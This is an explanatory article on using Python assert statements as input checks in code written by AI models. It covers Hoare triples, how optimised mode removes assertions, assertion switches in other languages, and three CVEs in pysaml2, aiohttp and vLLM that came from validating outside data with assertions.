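# Assertions as input checks in code written by AI models, and their limits as a safety check

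## What an assertion is and why it can look like a safety check

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops normal execution if the computer checks the condition and finds it false. Programmers have used assertions for decades to catch their own mistakes, and many put them at the start of a piece of code to reject inputs it cannot handle. AI models can write assertions too. These can look like a safety measure for code that no person has read closely, because a program that stops on bad data seems safer than one that continues.

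Programs consist largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that each perform one calculation or task. Other code *calls* a function by giving its name and supplying inputs (also called "arguments"), and the function returns a result. The University of Vermont's textbook chapter *Introduction to functions* notes that this is convenient because whoever calls a function need not worry about what goes on inside it. But someone who never looks inside may not know that the function gives nonsense for certain inputs, and those inputs may be typed by a stranger or come from another function with a bug.

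When an error occurs in a running Python program, such as a division by zero, Python raises an *exception*, a signal that interrupts the normal order of execution. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that exceptions are not always fatal. A programmer can write a handler, a block of code that runs when a particular kind of exception occurs, and the program then continues. If no handler matches, the program stops with an error message.

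An assertion in Python consists of the word `assert`, a condition and, optionally, a message. If the condition is true, execution moves on to the next line. If it is false, Python raises an `AssertionError`. This normally ends the function that contains the assertion, but whether it ends the whole program depends on whether a handler elsewhere catches the exception. An early version of the Python documentation's *Assert statements* introduces them as a way to insert "debugging assertions", which is a more modest purpose than safety. Whoever runs the program can also switch off all its assertions.

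### The cone function

Task 731 of MBPP+, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) made up of short Python exercises, asks for the lateral surface of a cone: the area of its curved side, without the base. The inputs are the radius r and the height h. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, a study of whether models write input checks, print the benchmark's reference solution with its four assertions:

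```
import math

def lateralsurface_cone(r, h):
    assert isinstance(r, (int, float)), "invalid inputs"
    assert isinstance(h, (int, float)), "invalid inputs"
    assert r > 0, "invalid inputs"
    assert h > 0, "invalid inputs"
    l = math.sqrt(r * r + h * h)
    return math.pi * r * l
```

The first two assertions require r and h to be numbers, whole or decimal, and the other two require them to be positive. The order matters because Python cannot check whether text is greater than zero.

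For a cone with r = 3 and h = 4, both values are positive numbers, so all four conditions are true and execution continues to the next line. That line computes the slant height l, the distance from the tip of the cone to the edge of its base, as the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The last line multiplies π by 3 and by 5 and returns about 47.12.

Now suppose that a bug elsewhere turns the height into −4. The fourth assertion is false, Python raises an `AssertionError` with the message "invalid inputs", and the calling code gets no area. Delete the four assertions and the same call goes through without complaint. Squaring −4 gives 16, the slant height is 5 again, and the function returns 47.12, the very number that belongs to the real cone. Nothing in the output would lead anyone to suspect the input. (A radius of −3 gives −47.12, which a person might notice and another function might not.)

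The two type assertions matter less, because without them a height given as text would still cause an error one line later, where Python cannot multiply text by text. For their tests, Lim and colleagues kept only bad inputs on which the reference solution runs to the end once its assertions are removed, since an input that crashes the program anyway reveals little about whether the program checks its inputs.

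A model usually receives the cone task as a description in words, without the assertions. The usual tests also leave out bad inputs, so a program with no input checks can pass every test.

### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

A *precondition* is what must be true of a function's inputs for its result to be reliable. For the cone function, the precondition is that r and h are numbers greater than zero. A *postcondition* is what must be true of the result if the precondition held. For the cone function, the postcondition is that the returned value equals πr√(r² + h²). Together, the precondition and postcondition are the function's *contract*, though Lim and colleagues use "contract" to mean only preconditions. The cone function's assertions check only the precondition, and no line in the function checks the result.

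In 1969 the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare gave these ideas a compact notation. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R, where the middle letter stands for the program. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, gives the form in universal use today, the *Hoare triple*:

{P} C {Q}

This means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition.

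The clause "and C finishes" matters, as Hoare's own example shows. His program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. Assuming only that the numbers are whole and not negative, Hoare proved that when the program finishes, the quotient times y plus the remainder equals x, and the remainder is smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true then, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare therefore called the property necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

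A triple also doesn't specify what happens when P is false. For the cone, let C be the last two lines of the function. Apart from the limits of computer arithmetic, {P} C {Q} is true because those two lines produce the right area when given positive numbers. If the height is −4, the function without its assertions could return anything and the triple would still be true.

Putting the assertions in front of C changes the position. A false condition raises an exception, so execution reaches the last two lines only when P holds. It follows that, for any inputs whatever, if the function returns a value in the normal way, that value is the lateral surface of a real cone. In Hoare's terms the precondition has shrunk to "true", the condition that every input meets:

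{true} assert P; C {Q}

This is arguably the best reason to see an assertion as a safety check, because the guarantee no longer depends on the caller passing valid inputs. But this holds only if the assertions run and {P} C {Q} was true to begin with. A caller that passes bad inputs now gets an exception instead of a wrong answer, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the rest of the system does next.

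The triple is a claim about every possible run of a program, which a person or a proof tool establishes by reasoning about the program's text. The `assert` line tests the values present at one moment in one run. Both are called "assertions" for historical reasons, and they are easy to confuse.

### From Turing's talk to "design by contract"

On 24 June 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk called "Checking a large routine" at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. Leroy reproduces most of the text. Turing began with five four-digit numbers and their total, 26104. A checker has to verify the sum in one sitting, because digits carry over from each column to the next. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to do the same for programs,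 by making "assertions about the various states that the machine can reach". These assertions were for a person to check on paper, and the machine never evaluated them.

Turing's example was a routine that computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. The claim to check was that a machine starting with n in one line of its store would stop with n! in another, provided that n! was less than 2⁴⁰. Turing said he had ignored this proviso, which fails from n = 15 onwards. F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones, who published a corrected version of the talk in 1984, found that the routine also appears to work for n = 0, but that the assertions do not prove it. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* restates the routine for a modern proof tool, with the precondition n ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result equals n!. Filliâtre counts Turing's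 proof as one of the very first program proofs, and stating the exact condition under which the code works was already a separate problem from writing the code.

Robert Floyd, an American computer scientist, arrived at a similar method 18 years later. His *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) attached a proposition to every arrow in a program's flowchart and set out what one must prove at each step. If those proofs succeed, then whenever the initial values satisfy one relation, the final values satisfy another. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Hoare's 1969 paper extended Floyd's treatment from flowcharts to program text and described preconditions as conditions "of successful use".

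Run-time checks, which the computer performs while a program runs, have a different origin. In the 1960s Hoare worked on a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for the language Algol. It added a test to every access to an array (a numbered list of values), so that a program could not read or write beyond the list's ends. The tests slowed programs down considerably, but the compiler's customers thought the protection was worth it. In *Assertions*, Hoare (2003) recalled that they knew how often the tests caught errors in real use and did not want even the option of removing them.

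Bertrand Meyer combined the two lines in the programming language Eiffel, where preconditions and postconditions are part of a function's text and the computer can test them as the program runs. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, explained the idea with a Paris courier service. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 10 kilograms, the courier owes the client nothing. Likewise, a function whose precondition is false is not required to do anything in particular.

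Under Meyer's contract, a false precondition means a bug in the calling code, and a false postcondition means a bug in the function itself. He regarded the checks mainly as a debugging aid, and Eiffel let the programmer choose how many of them to run, from none to all. Hoare's customers, by contrast, wanted their checks on in production.

### Code written by models

Code written by models now ranges from single functions to whole programs. Lim and colleagues test single functions, like the cone function, that a model writes from a short description. Agents write the whole programs. An agent is a model that works in a loop, editing files, running the program, reading the error messages and trying again, often for hours and with little supervision.

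In a test of a single function, the caller is a test script that somebody else wrote. In an agent's program, the same model has often written both the function and the code that calls it, so it has written both sides of Meyer's contract. If the model gets the meaning of a value wrong (centimetres for metres, say), the same error can appear in both the call and the assertion that is supposed to catch it. A person reviewing a ten-line function can compare its assertions with the task, but few people will do that for every function in a program of many thousands of lines. An automatic check would be most valuable for programs of that size.

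### The argument for assertions as a safety check

Call code safe if it does nothing unacceptable, whatever inputs it receives. The case for relying on assertions then comes down to an argument with five premises. Assertions make model-written code safe if:

1. they run;
2. passing them means that the code will behave acceptably;
3. failing them leaves the system in a safe state;
4. the model writes them;
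5. they state the right condition.

The reasoning goes by cases. The model has written assertions and they run, so any input to a function either passes or fails them. If it passes, the code behaves acceptably, and if it fails, the system ends up in a safe state, so nothing unacceptable happens either way.

The fifth premise overlaps with the second, since a condition that lets bad inputs through is unlikely to guarantee good behaviour. They are still worth separating, because code can go wrong even when its conditions are right. For example, a model could write all four of the cone's assertions correctly and then multiply by h instead of l in the last line. The call with r = 3 and h = 4 would pass every check and return the wrong result, 37.70. A condition can also be too strict. An assertion that required whole numbers would reject a valid cone of radius 2.5, and a program that keeps stopping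 on valid inputs may cause harm if someone depends on its output.

Success on one premise does not make up for failure on another. Correct assertions do nothing if someone has switched them off, and an assertion that fails when it should may still stop a program halfway through a job that it should have either finished or never started.

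## How assert statements are switched off, and why languages allow it

Whether a Python assertion runs depends on how someone starts the program. The same file can check its inputs on one machine and skip the checks on another, so anyone relying on assertions to run is relying on the person or script that launches the code as well as on the code itself.

### What Python does with an assert statement

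An `assert` statement is shorthand for two nested `if` statements, as Python's reference pages set out. In current syntax, the cone function's third assertion is equivalent to this:

```
if __debug__:
    if not r > 0:
        raise AssertionError("invalid inputs")
```

According to Python's *Built-in Constants*, the constant `__debug__` is true unless Python is started with the `-O` option, and assigning it another value is a syntax error. Early versions of Python let a program disable its own assertions by setting `__debug__` to false, but a later change to the compiler prevented this.

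Python's *Command line and environment* describes three settings that remove assertions:

- `-O` removes `assert` statements and any other code that depends on `__debug__` being true.
- `-OO` does the same and also discards docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of functions.
- `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` is an environment variable, a named setting that programs inherit from the system or script that starts them. Any non-empty text in it has the effect of `-O`, and the number 2 has the effect of `-OO`.

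Because any text counts, `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=no` removes the assertions too. Running Python with any of these settings is called optimised mode.

In optimised mode, Python removes `assert` statements before the program runs. When it compiles a file into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the interpreter, it produces no instructions for them. Python also saves the bytecode of imported files to disk for reuse, so it needs a different filename for each mode. According to the Fedora Project, Python 3.9 saves the bytecode for `basename.py` as `basename.cpython-39.pyc` in normal mode, and inserts `.opt-1` or `.opt-2` before `.pyc` for `-O` and `-OO`. Cannon (2015) proposed this naming scheme in *PEP 488*.

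Suppose a file `cone.py` contains the cone function and, below it, the line `print(round(lateralsurface_cone(-3, 4), 2))`. Leaving out the lines that locate the error, the two modes give:

```
$ python cone.py
AssertionError: invalid inputs

$ python -O cone.py
-47.12
```

In normal mode the assertion that r is positive stops the call, but in optimised mode only the last two lines of the function remain, and they return the negative area. The program then exits with a success status. A script that adds up the sheet metal needed for a hundred cones would subtract this cone's area from the total and continue.

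### Why the author cannot tell

The programmer who writes a function rarely starts the program that uses it. Someone else imports the function into an application, and a third person may write the script that launches the application on a server. If that script sets `PYTHONOPTIMIZE`, every Python program it starts inherits the setting, which also applies to the libraries those programs import. Whoever launches Python can prevent this with the `-E` or `-I` option, which makes Python ignore all of its environment variables, but the programmer who wrote the function can't.

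An agent is in the same position. It may write the cone function and a test that expects an `AssertionError` for a radius of −3, then run the test in normal mode and see it pass. That result is correct, but it applies only when the program also runs in normal mode.

Python can run precompiled files without their source, so a company could compile a library in optimised mode, which removes assertions, and ship only the bytecode. The library would then run without assertions however customers started Python.

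A function can at least check whether it is running in optimised mode. The line `if not __debug__: raise RuntimeError("assertions are off")` still runs in that mode and stops the program. But it is just as easy to check the input directly with `if r <= 0: raise ValueError("invalid inputs")`, which no assertion switch removes.

People also switch assertions off by accident, partly because of the option's name. Until 2018 the documentation said that `-O` turned on "basic optimizations". Python's *Clarify docs for -O and -OO command line options* (2018) changed this to say that the option removes assertions, and noted that this reduces file size, not running time. Nick Coghlan (2013), one of Python's core developers, had explained that the option did little else because Python always applied the optimisations its developers considered safe and never applied those they considered unsafe. In an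 exchange with Barry Warsaw (2013), another core developer, Maciej Fijalkowski argued that nobody would object to an option called `--remove-asserts`, and that the trouble came from people who assumed `-O` would make their code faster. Python also has no standard option that removes only docstrings, so a team that uses `-OO` to save memory loses its assertions too.

Other programmers switch assertions off on purpose, because they learned to. A Real Python tutorial tells programmers to use assertions while they develop and test, then switch to optimised mode to get the code ready for real use. In *Improve the assert statement documentation to clarify impact of -O and optimization*, a request to improve Python's documentation, davidlbaird asked for a reminder to library developers that critical logic that relies on `assert` can break in this mode.

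### The switch in other languages

In *deprecating .pyo and -O*, a 2012 discussion among Python's developers, one participant called the removal of assertions in production a notion from C that doesn't map well to Python. Löwis (2012) replied that C#, Java and Delphi have the same kind of switch. The defaults differ a good deal, though:

| Language and form | Checked by default? | What changes this |
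|---|---|---|
| Python `assert` | Yes | `-O`, `-OO` or `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` at start-up |
| C `assert` | Yes | Defining `NDEBUG` when compiling |
| Java `assert` | No | `-enableassertions` at start-up |
| Rust `assert!` | Yes | Nothing |
| Rust `debug_assert!` | Only in unoptimised builds | A compiler setting |
| C++26 contracts | In the GCC compiler, yes | A compiler setting |
| C++26 contracts labelled `enforced` | Yes | Nothing |

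In C, `assert` is a macro, a piece of text that the compiler replaces with other text before compiling. In a small header file in Docs.rs' *ic-sqlite-vfs 0.2.2*, `assert(expr)` normally becomes a test that calls `abort()`, which kills the program, if `expr` is false. If the name `NDEBUG` ("no debug") is defined, it becomes `((void)0)`, which does nothing. C leaves assertions on by default, but CMake, a widely used build tool, defines `NDEBUG` in its standard release builds. A project can also reverse the default. The developers of the database engine SQLite did so in September 2005, making assertions "opt-in rather than opt-out" (SQLite, 2005).

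Java's switch can apply to single classes or packages, so a team can turn on assertions for its own code and leave them off elsewhere. Rust programmers choose between `assert!`, which always runs, and `debug_assert!`, which can be switched off, so a reader can tell from the code that an `assert!` check will run.

C++ is moving towards a choice of that sort, after a long dispute. Its next standard, C++26, adds contracts: `pre` and `post` state a function's preconditions and postconditions, and `contract_assert` states a condition in between. As Berne (2026), in *Assertion-Control Objects*, explains, these forms record only that the programmer expects a condition to be true, and settings outside the source code control everything else. think-cell's *Trip Report*, a software company's account of a committee meeting, describes the four modes:

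- *ignore*: the program does not evaluate the condition.
- *observe*: if the condition is false, the program calls a handler (which might write to a log) and then continues.
- *enforce*: the program calls the handler and then terminates.
- *quick_enforce*: the program terminates without calling a handler.

Version 16.1 of the GCC compiler, announced on 30 April in *GCC 16.1 Released* (Biener, 2026), supports contracts experimentally. It uses the enforce mode by default, and wrocpp's *contracts 2026* gives the compiler flag that selects another mode. In observe mode, the program logs a failed check and then continues with the same input, so a cone of radius −3 would produce a log entry and then an area of −47.12.

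In large C++ programs, it is harder to tell whether a check will run. The compiler often puts a copy of the same small function in several files, and the linker, which joins the files into one program, keeps only one copy. If a team compiles one file with enforce and another with ignore, whether the check runs can depend on which copy the linker keeps.

Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that the approval ballot for C++26 failed, mostly over contracts, though all earlier C++ ballots had passed unanimously. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the ballot among national bodies as starting on 31 July 2026 and lasting 12 weeks. The C++ Alliance urged those bodies to vote No, arguing that contracts had skipped a proper technical evaluation. Sutter disputes this and describes repeated hearings that often took several days. On 21 November the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8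 abstentions, to send out a revised C++26 that keeps contracts and adds a label for conditions that the program must always enforce. Sutter expects a second ballot, so C++26 is not yet a published standard.

With the label, a C++ version of the cone function would begin like this:

```
double lateralsurface_cone(double r, double h)
    pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(r > 0)
    pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(h > 0);
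```

If r is −3, the function body never runs, whichever mode the rest of the program uses. The code omits the type checks because a C++ compiler already rejects text where a function requires a number. *Controlling Contract-Assertion Properties* (Berne, 2026) proposes a more general system of such labels, which the committee is considering for C++29.

### Checked, ignored or assumed

A program that meets an assertion can check it or ignore it. A compiler can also *assume* it, which means that it takes the condition as a fact and simplifies the rest of the code accordingly. The result may run faster, and C++ has had a separate `assume` attribute for this purpose since 2023. Assuming a condition sounds like a milder version of ignoring it, but it can do more damage. Take this C function, where `areas` is a list of ten numbers in positions 0 to 9:

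```
int area_at(int i) {
    assert(i >= 0 && i < 10);
    if (i < 0 || i >= 10) return -1;
    return areas[i];
}
```

The `if` line repeats the assertion's test as a precaution. Suppose a bug elsewhere leads to a call with i = 12. If the program checks the assertion, it stops. If it ignores the assertion, the `if` line catches the bad value and the function returns −1. If the compiler assumes the assertion is true, it may delete the `if` line, because that test can never succeed when i is between 0 and 9. The program then reads whatever is in memory beyond the end of the list.

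A compiler may assume that an assertion P is true because the Hoare triple {P} C {Q} does not constrain runs in which P is false. The compiler can then replace C with any code that behaves the same when P is true, which allows it to remove C's safeguards for when P is false. Those safeguards would remain if the assertion were only ignored, because C would still run as the programmer wrote it.

A participant in *Contracts, Undefined Behavior, and Defensive Programming*, a discussion among users of the language D, objected to merging the two meanings because a false assumption could corrupt memory or send the program into an infinite loop, even inside functions that D marks as safe. Python's `-O` and the ignore mode of C++26 ignore assertions without assuming they are true.

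### Work that disappears with the assertion

Optimised mode removes the whole `assert` statement, including any work that its condition does. Consider two lines from a program for a cash machine:

```
assert account.withdraw(50), "withdrawal failed"
dispense_cash(50)
```

In normal mode, `withdraw` subtracts 50 from the balance and returns true, the assertion passes, and the machine pays out. In optimised mode, the program never calls `withdraw`, so the machine pays out but the balance stays the same. The C macro has the same effect, because `((void)0)` does not include the original expression.

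This is worse than losing a check, since the program now goes wrong on perfectly good inputs. The usual remedy is to do the work on a line of its own and assert only its result:

```
ok = account.withdraw(50)
assert ok, "withdrawal failed"
dispense_cash(50)
```

Now the withdrawal always happens, although in optimised mode the machine still pays out after a failed one. That needs an explicit check.

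Python's developers disagreed about who is at fault in such cases. In a 2015 discussion of PEP 488, Benjamin Peterson wanted to replace `-O` with options such as `--no-asserts`, because an optimisation level ideally shouldn't change what a program means. Angelico (2015) answered that removing assertions shouldn't change the meaning of a well-written program. That is a fair definition of how to use `assert`, but it doesn't show whether a given program is well written. Running the tests both with and without `-O` helps to find out. A test that checked the balance in the first cash-machine program would pass in normal mode and fail under `-O`. SQLite's developers similarly run their tests on three different builds, only one of which has assertions switched on, and require the same answers from all three.

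### Should assertions stay on in production?

The main argument for letting programmers switch assertions off is that they slow a program down, some of them prohibitively. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that is left, so searching a million entries takes about 20 comparisons. The list must be sorted for this to work, but an assertion that checks the order has to compare each entry with the next, which takes up to 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many as the search. A programmer could reasonably want that check during testing but not in production.

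Leaving assertions on makes SQLite run about three times slower. Version 3.22.0, from January 2018, contained 5,290 of them, many in code where speed matters. Fewer Python programmers use assertions that heavily, and Cannon (2015) said in the PEP 488 discussion that removing them has no effect on speed unless a program uses many of them or they do slow calculations.

SQLite's developers also have a principled reason for switching assertions off. In their code, `assert(X)` means that they have a proof that X is always true. The assertion documents that proof for later readers and, unlike a comment, is checked in hundreds of millions of test cases. Switching it off after testing should therefore lose nothing. Their documentation rejects the use of `assert` as a safety net or second line of defence. Warsaw similarly described his own use of it as executable documentation of things that can't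 possibly happen.

SQLite's developers use two other macros, `ALWAYS(X)` and `NEVER(X)`, for conditions that they believe but haven't proved. During testing, these also stop the program if the belief is wrong. In the released version they stay in the code as ordinary tests, followed by a simple action such as a `return`. One `ALWAYS` test guards a loop that searches a linked list, a chain of records in which each points to the next, for an item that should always be there. If a bug elsewhere has damaged the list, the test keeps the loop from running off the end. Version 3.22.0 had 88 `ALWAYS` and 63 `NEVER` macros.

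By this standard, the cone function should not use assertions to check its inputs. SQLite uses `assert` for the preconditions of internal functions, where its developers also wrote the callers and can argue that no call breaks the condition. Strangers may call the cone function, so nobody can prove that r will always be positive. The check on r belongs with the checks that SQLite keeps in its released code.

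Hoare made the best-known case against switching checks off in *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973). He thought it absurd to run elaborate checks while debugging, when nobody relies on the results, and then remove them in production, when a wrong result could be expensive or disastrous. He compared this to a sailor who wears a life jacket while training on dry land and takes it off when he goes to sea. Customers of his Algol compiler had also wanted to keep their array checks on in production.

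There is now evidence that some checks barely slow very large programs. *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that Apple and Google keep checks switched on in the C++ standard library, the ready-made code that most C++ programs use. Many of these checks are similar to Hoare's array checks. Across hundreds of millions of lines of code, they slow programs by 0.3% on average. At Google, only five services opted out entirely, and programmers bypassed individual checks in only seven places. The checks led to fixes for over 1,000 bugs at Google and cut the rate of crashes from invalid memory access by 30%.

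These numbers are consistent with SQLite's. The library checks are mostly single comparisons, and a good compiler can remove many that it can prove unnecessary, whereas SQLite's developers wrote their assertions expecting them to be switched off in production. Google's result therefore supports leaving fast checks on, but has little bearing on slower ones, such as checking inside a binary search that the array is sorted. It also doesn't settle what a program should do when a check fails, since an active assertion can stop a service that might otherwise have kept running.

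In *Asserts in Python stdlib code (datetime.py)* (2013), one of Python's own developers couldn't remember ever wanting to remove assertions from a production system. In the same discussion, Coghlan defended the option on behalf of people who run Python on small devices with little memory.

The cone function's checks are much more like Google's than like the sortedness check. The function runs two type tests and two comparisons before a square root and some multiplication. Leaving the checks on wouldn't noticeably slow a program unless it computed millions of cones. But Python's `-O` switch removes every assertion, fast or slow, whether its condition has been proved or depends on a stranger's input. Someone who uses `-O` to remove one slow check in one file also removes the checks on r and h.

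## The difference between an assertion and input validation

An assertion guards against the programmer's own mistakes, while input validation deals with bad data that will arrive however good the program is. A condition that could be false even in a program with no bugs usually calls for input validation rather than an assertion. If a function sorts a list and then asserts that the list is in order, only a bug can make the assertion fail. If someone enters 31 February as a date of birth on a website, nothing is wrong with the program, and rejecting the date is part of its ordinary work.

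Tim Peters, who wrote Python's `datetime` module, made the same distinction in *Asserts in Python stdlib code (datetime.py)*. He wanted assertions used for conditions that should never fail, and never for data from users or anything else the programmer thinks may fail. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, explained that the `assert` statement was designed to be disabled globally, by a switch outside the author's control, and not as shorthand for an `if` test that raises an error. He also doubted that a clearly named option such as `--remove-asserts` would help, because programmers would write essential checks as assertions and tell users not to use the option. That advice would be impractical because the option applies to every library at once.

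### The my_exp example

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, makes this a rule in its secure coding guide for Python. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0037* tells programmers to presume that assertions may be off in production. It rules out `assert` for security checks (including input validation), for error handling, and for any condition whose removal would affect correctness or security. Its example is a function that computes eˣ and accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 709. With a shorter error message, it looks like this:

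```
def my_exp(x):
    assert x in range(1, 710), "invalid argument"
    return math.exp(x)
```

The upper limit comes from the computer's arithmetic. e⁷⁰⁹ is about 8.2 × 10³⁰⁷, close to the largest number that `float`, Python's usual type for numbers with a decimal point, can hold, and e⁷¹⁰ is too large. The compliant version replaces the assertion with an explicit check:

```
def my_exp(x):
    if x not in range(1, 710):
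        raise ValueError("invalid argument")
    return math.exp(x)
```

OpenSSF runs both versions on two valid inputs and three invalid ones, in normal and optimised mode:

| Input | `assert`, normal mode | `assert`, optimised mode | Explicit check, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718… | 2.718… | 2.718… |
| 709 | 8.218… × 10³⁰⁷ | 8.218… × 10³⁰⁷ | 8.218… × 10³⁰⁷ |
| 710 | Rejected | Error: "math range error" | Rejected |
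| 0 | Rejected | 1.0 | Rejected |
| "b" | Rejected | Error: "must be real number, not str" | Rejected |

In optimised mode, 710 and "b" still fail because `math.exp` cannot handle them. But 710 raises an `OverflowError` and "b" raises a `TypeError`, so a handler that catches only `AssertionError` would miss both. The input 0 raises no exception. Neither would 2.5, which returns about 12.18, or −1000, which returns 0.0.

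The result 1.0 is mathematically correct for e⁰. Whether accepting 0 does harm depends on why the author excluded it, which the function doesn't record. If 0 stands for a missing measurement elsewhere in the program, the caller now has a plausible number computed from no data. The exclusion of 0 disappears silently because it existed only in the assertion, while `math.exp` happens to enforce the other limit.

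### Hard cases

The cone function is harder to classify if it belongs to a library. An assertion suits calls from inside the library, as in SQLite. When someone else's program passes a negative height, the bug is the caller's under Meyer's contract. But the library's author can't find that bug by testing the library, and with enough users it is certain to turn up, so to the author it is bad data from outside.

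Public functions usually validate their arguments with explicit checks, while the internal functions behind them use assertions. In Python's `datetime` module, for example, asking for a date in month 13 raises a `ValueError`, while internal functions assert that the month is between 1 and 12. The module contained 53 assertions in 2013, including one that four years have 4 × 365 + 1 days.

Python's standard library does not always keep to this distinction. A participant in *Mismatch between assert's semantics and how it's used (-O, -OO, disable)* pointed to its code for threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Python creates "dummy" objects to represent threads that other software started, and a program cannot sensibly wait for one to finish. Trying to do so raises an error in normal mode but not in optimised mode. The participant argued that nobody would want to remove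 any of that file's assertions in production. Another replied that Python's developers regularly run their tests in both modes, so the code is not broken. Both can be right, because the tests show that correct programs still work, but the missing check matters when a program contains a mistake.

A condition can move from one category to the other when people outside a project can call the code it guards, as happened in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. In 2021 Johnson, in *Raise proper exceptions instead of using "assert"*, counted 89 assertions in Django that guarded against bad data. The developers agreed to replace those that users could trigger and to keep those that only a bug in Django could trigger. One reviewer thought the assertions in the password code were sanity checks that could stay. They required, for example, a password and a non-empty salt (text that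 Django mixes into a password before scrambling it for storage). Then Chris Jerdonek noticed that Django's documentation told users to call this code themselves when upgrading old passwords, and the team replaced those assertions too.

Assertions about logins are even harder to classify. Ubuntu's *Assertions in Launchpad*, a guide for the developers of a software collaboration site, approves of a method that begins by asserting that a user has logged in, because nobody should ever call it otherwise. OpenStack's *B101*, which documents a rule for finding risky assertions, uses almost the same check, `assert logged_in` followed by `display_assets()`, as its example. The two guides are compatible if Launchpad has already turned away anonymous visitors with an explicit check. The assertion then catches cases where a developer forgot that check. If there is no earlier check, only the assertion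 keeps anonymous visitors out, and optimised mode removes it. An older Red Hat article gives a similar example, a login function that asserts that the username and password are not empty. The assertion's message describes a missing value as the caller's mistake, but a visitor can leave a form blank without any bug in the program.

A configuration file downloaded from a stranger needs validation because the person who wrote it may be an attacker. Even a program free of bugs can receive a malicious file. The file can look like part of the program because it sits on the same disk as the code, often in the same folder, and the program reads it at start-up before any user has typed anything.

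### Three flaws in real software

Three Python libraries have had security flaws because they checked outside data with assertions. Each flaw has a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. All three flaws exist only when Python runs in optimised mode.

**pysaml2 (CVE-2017-1000433).** This library helps websites share a single login. One of its classes checked passwords like this:

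```
def _verify(self, pwd, user):
    assert is_equal(pwd, self.passwd[user])
```

The function looks up the user's stored password and asserts that it equals the one typed into the form. In normal mode, a wrong password raises an `AssertionError`, which the calling code catches to reply "Unknown user or wrong password". In optimised mode, the function does nothing, so the calling code receives no error and treats the login as successful. Nemec (2017) reported in *CVE-2017-1000433 python-pysaml2* that the form could then accept any password for any user. The lookup is also part of the assertion, so even an invented username raises no error in this function.

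A handler that catches `AssertionError` is a useful warning sign that an assertion is being used to validate input. People mistype passwords every day, and the author had plainly planned for that, so the assertion could fail without a bug in the code. openSUSE's *quick-fix-for-the-authentication-bypass-due-to-optimizations.patch* raises a `ValueError` from an explicit check and changes the handler to match. Version 4.5.0 of the library includes a fix. *CVE-2017-1000433* (2018), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw as high, with a score of 8.1. Red Hat rated it low for its own products, which included the library but had no supported configuration that could reach the faulty code.

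aiohttp is a library for building web servers. A browser can submit a form's fields and files as a series of parts, which aiohttp reads in a loop. *CVE-2025-69227*, an analysis of an aiohttp vulnerability by the security company Miggo, identifies three assertions that constrained the loop: every part must have a name, every part must end with a line break, and the reader must not continue past the end of the data.

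The code for the last of these counted each time the reader found that the data had already ended, and an assertion with the message "Reading after EOF" (end of file) required the count to stay below 3. In optimised mode the count still goes up, but nothing checks it. A specially crafted form can then keep the loop running forever, which uses up the processor and leaves the server unable to answer anyone else. The message seems to describe a bug in the reader, which may be why an assertion seemed suitable, but a stranger's data could make the condition false.

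Bull and Koston (2026), in *Replace asserts with exceptions*, replaced the assertions with explicit checks that raise a `ValueError`. They left one assertion right beside these checks, which requires that the variable holding the previous piece of data is not `None` (Python's marker for no value). The reader code sets that variable itself, and if it were `None`, the next line would fail anyway when it tried to join the two pieces. According to OSV's *GHSA-jj3x-wxrx-4x23* (2026), the attack works only on applications that use the library's `Request.post()` method. OSV rates the flaw 6.6 (medium), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-69227* (2026) rates it 7.5 (high) under an older version of the scoring system. Version 3.13.3 of the library fixed the flaw.

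**vLLM (CVE-2026-41523).** vLLM runs language models on a server. Users often download the models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish one, and each comes with a configuration file. For some models, the file names an activation function, a simple formula that a neural network applies to its numbers. vLLM read the name and then ran these lines, shown here without the error message:

```
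assert function_name.startswith("torch.nn.modules.")
fn = resolve_obj_by_qualname(function_name)()
```

The assertion restricts the name to `torch.nn.modules`, a collection of standard neural-network components. The next line imports the module given in the name, finds the named object there and calls that object. Without the assertion, the publisher of the model chooses what vLLM imports and calls. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory, explains that this lets an attacker run arbitrary code on the server with all of vLLM's privileges.

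The attack works only if the victim loads the malicious model, vLLM is running in optimised mode, and the model is a cross-encoder, a type that scores pairs of texts. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, records that version 0.22.0 fixed it. The advisory suggested replacing the assertion with an explicit check. It also warned that about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no validation, so a check in one place protects only that place.

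### The argument against validating with assert

The advice never to validate with `assert` rests on three premises:

1. Bad data will reach the program in production, so the check on it has to run there.
2. Whoever starts Python can remove every assertion, and the author of the code can't prevent it.
3. An explicit check does the same job, and no assertion switch removes it.

If all three are true, a programmer who validates with `assert` takes a risk and gains almost nothing.

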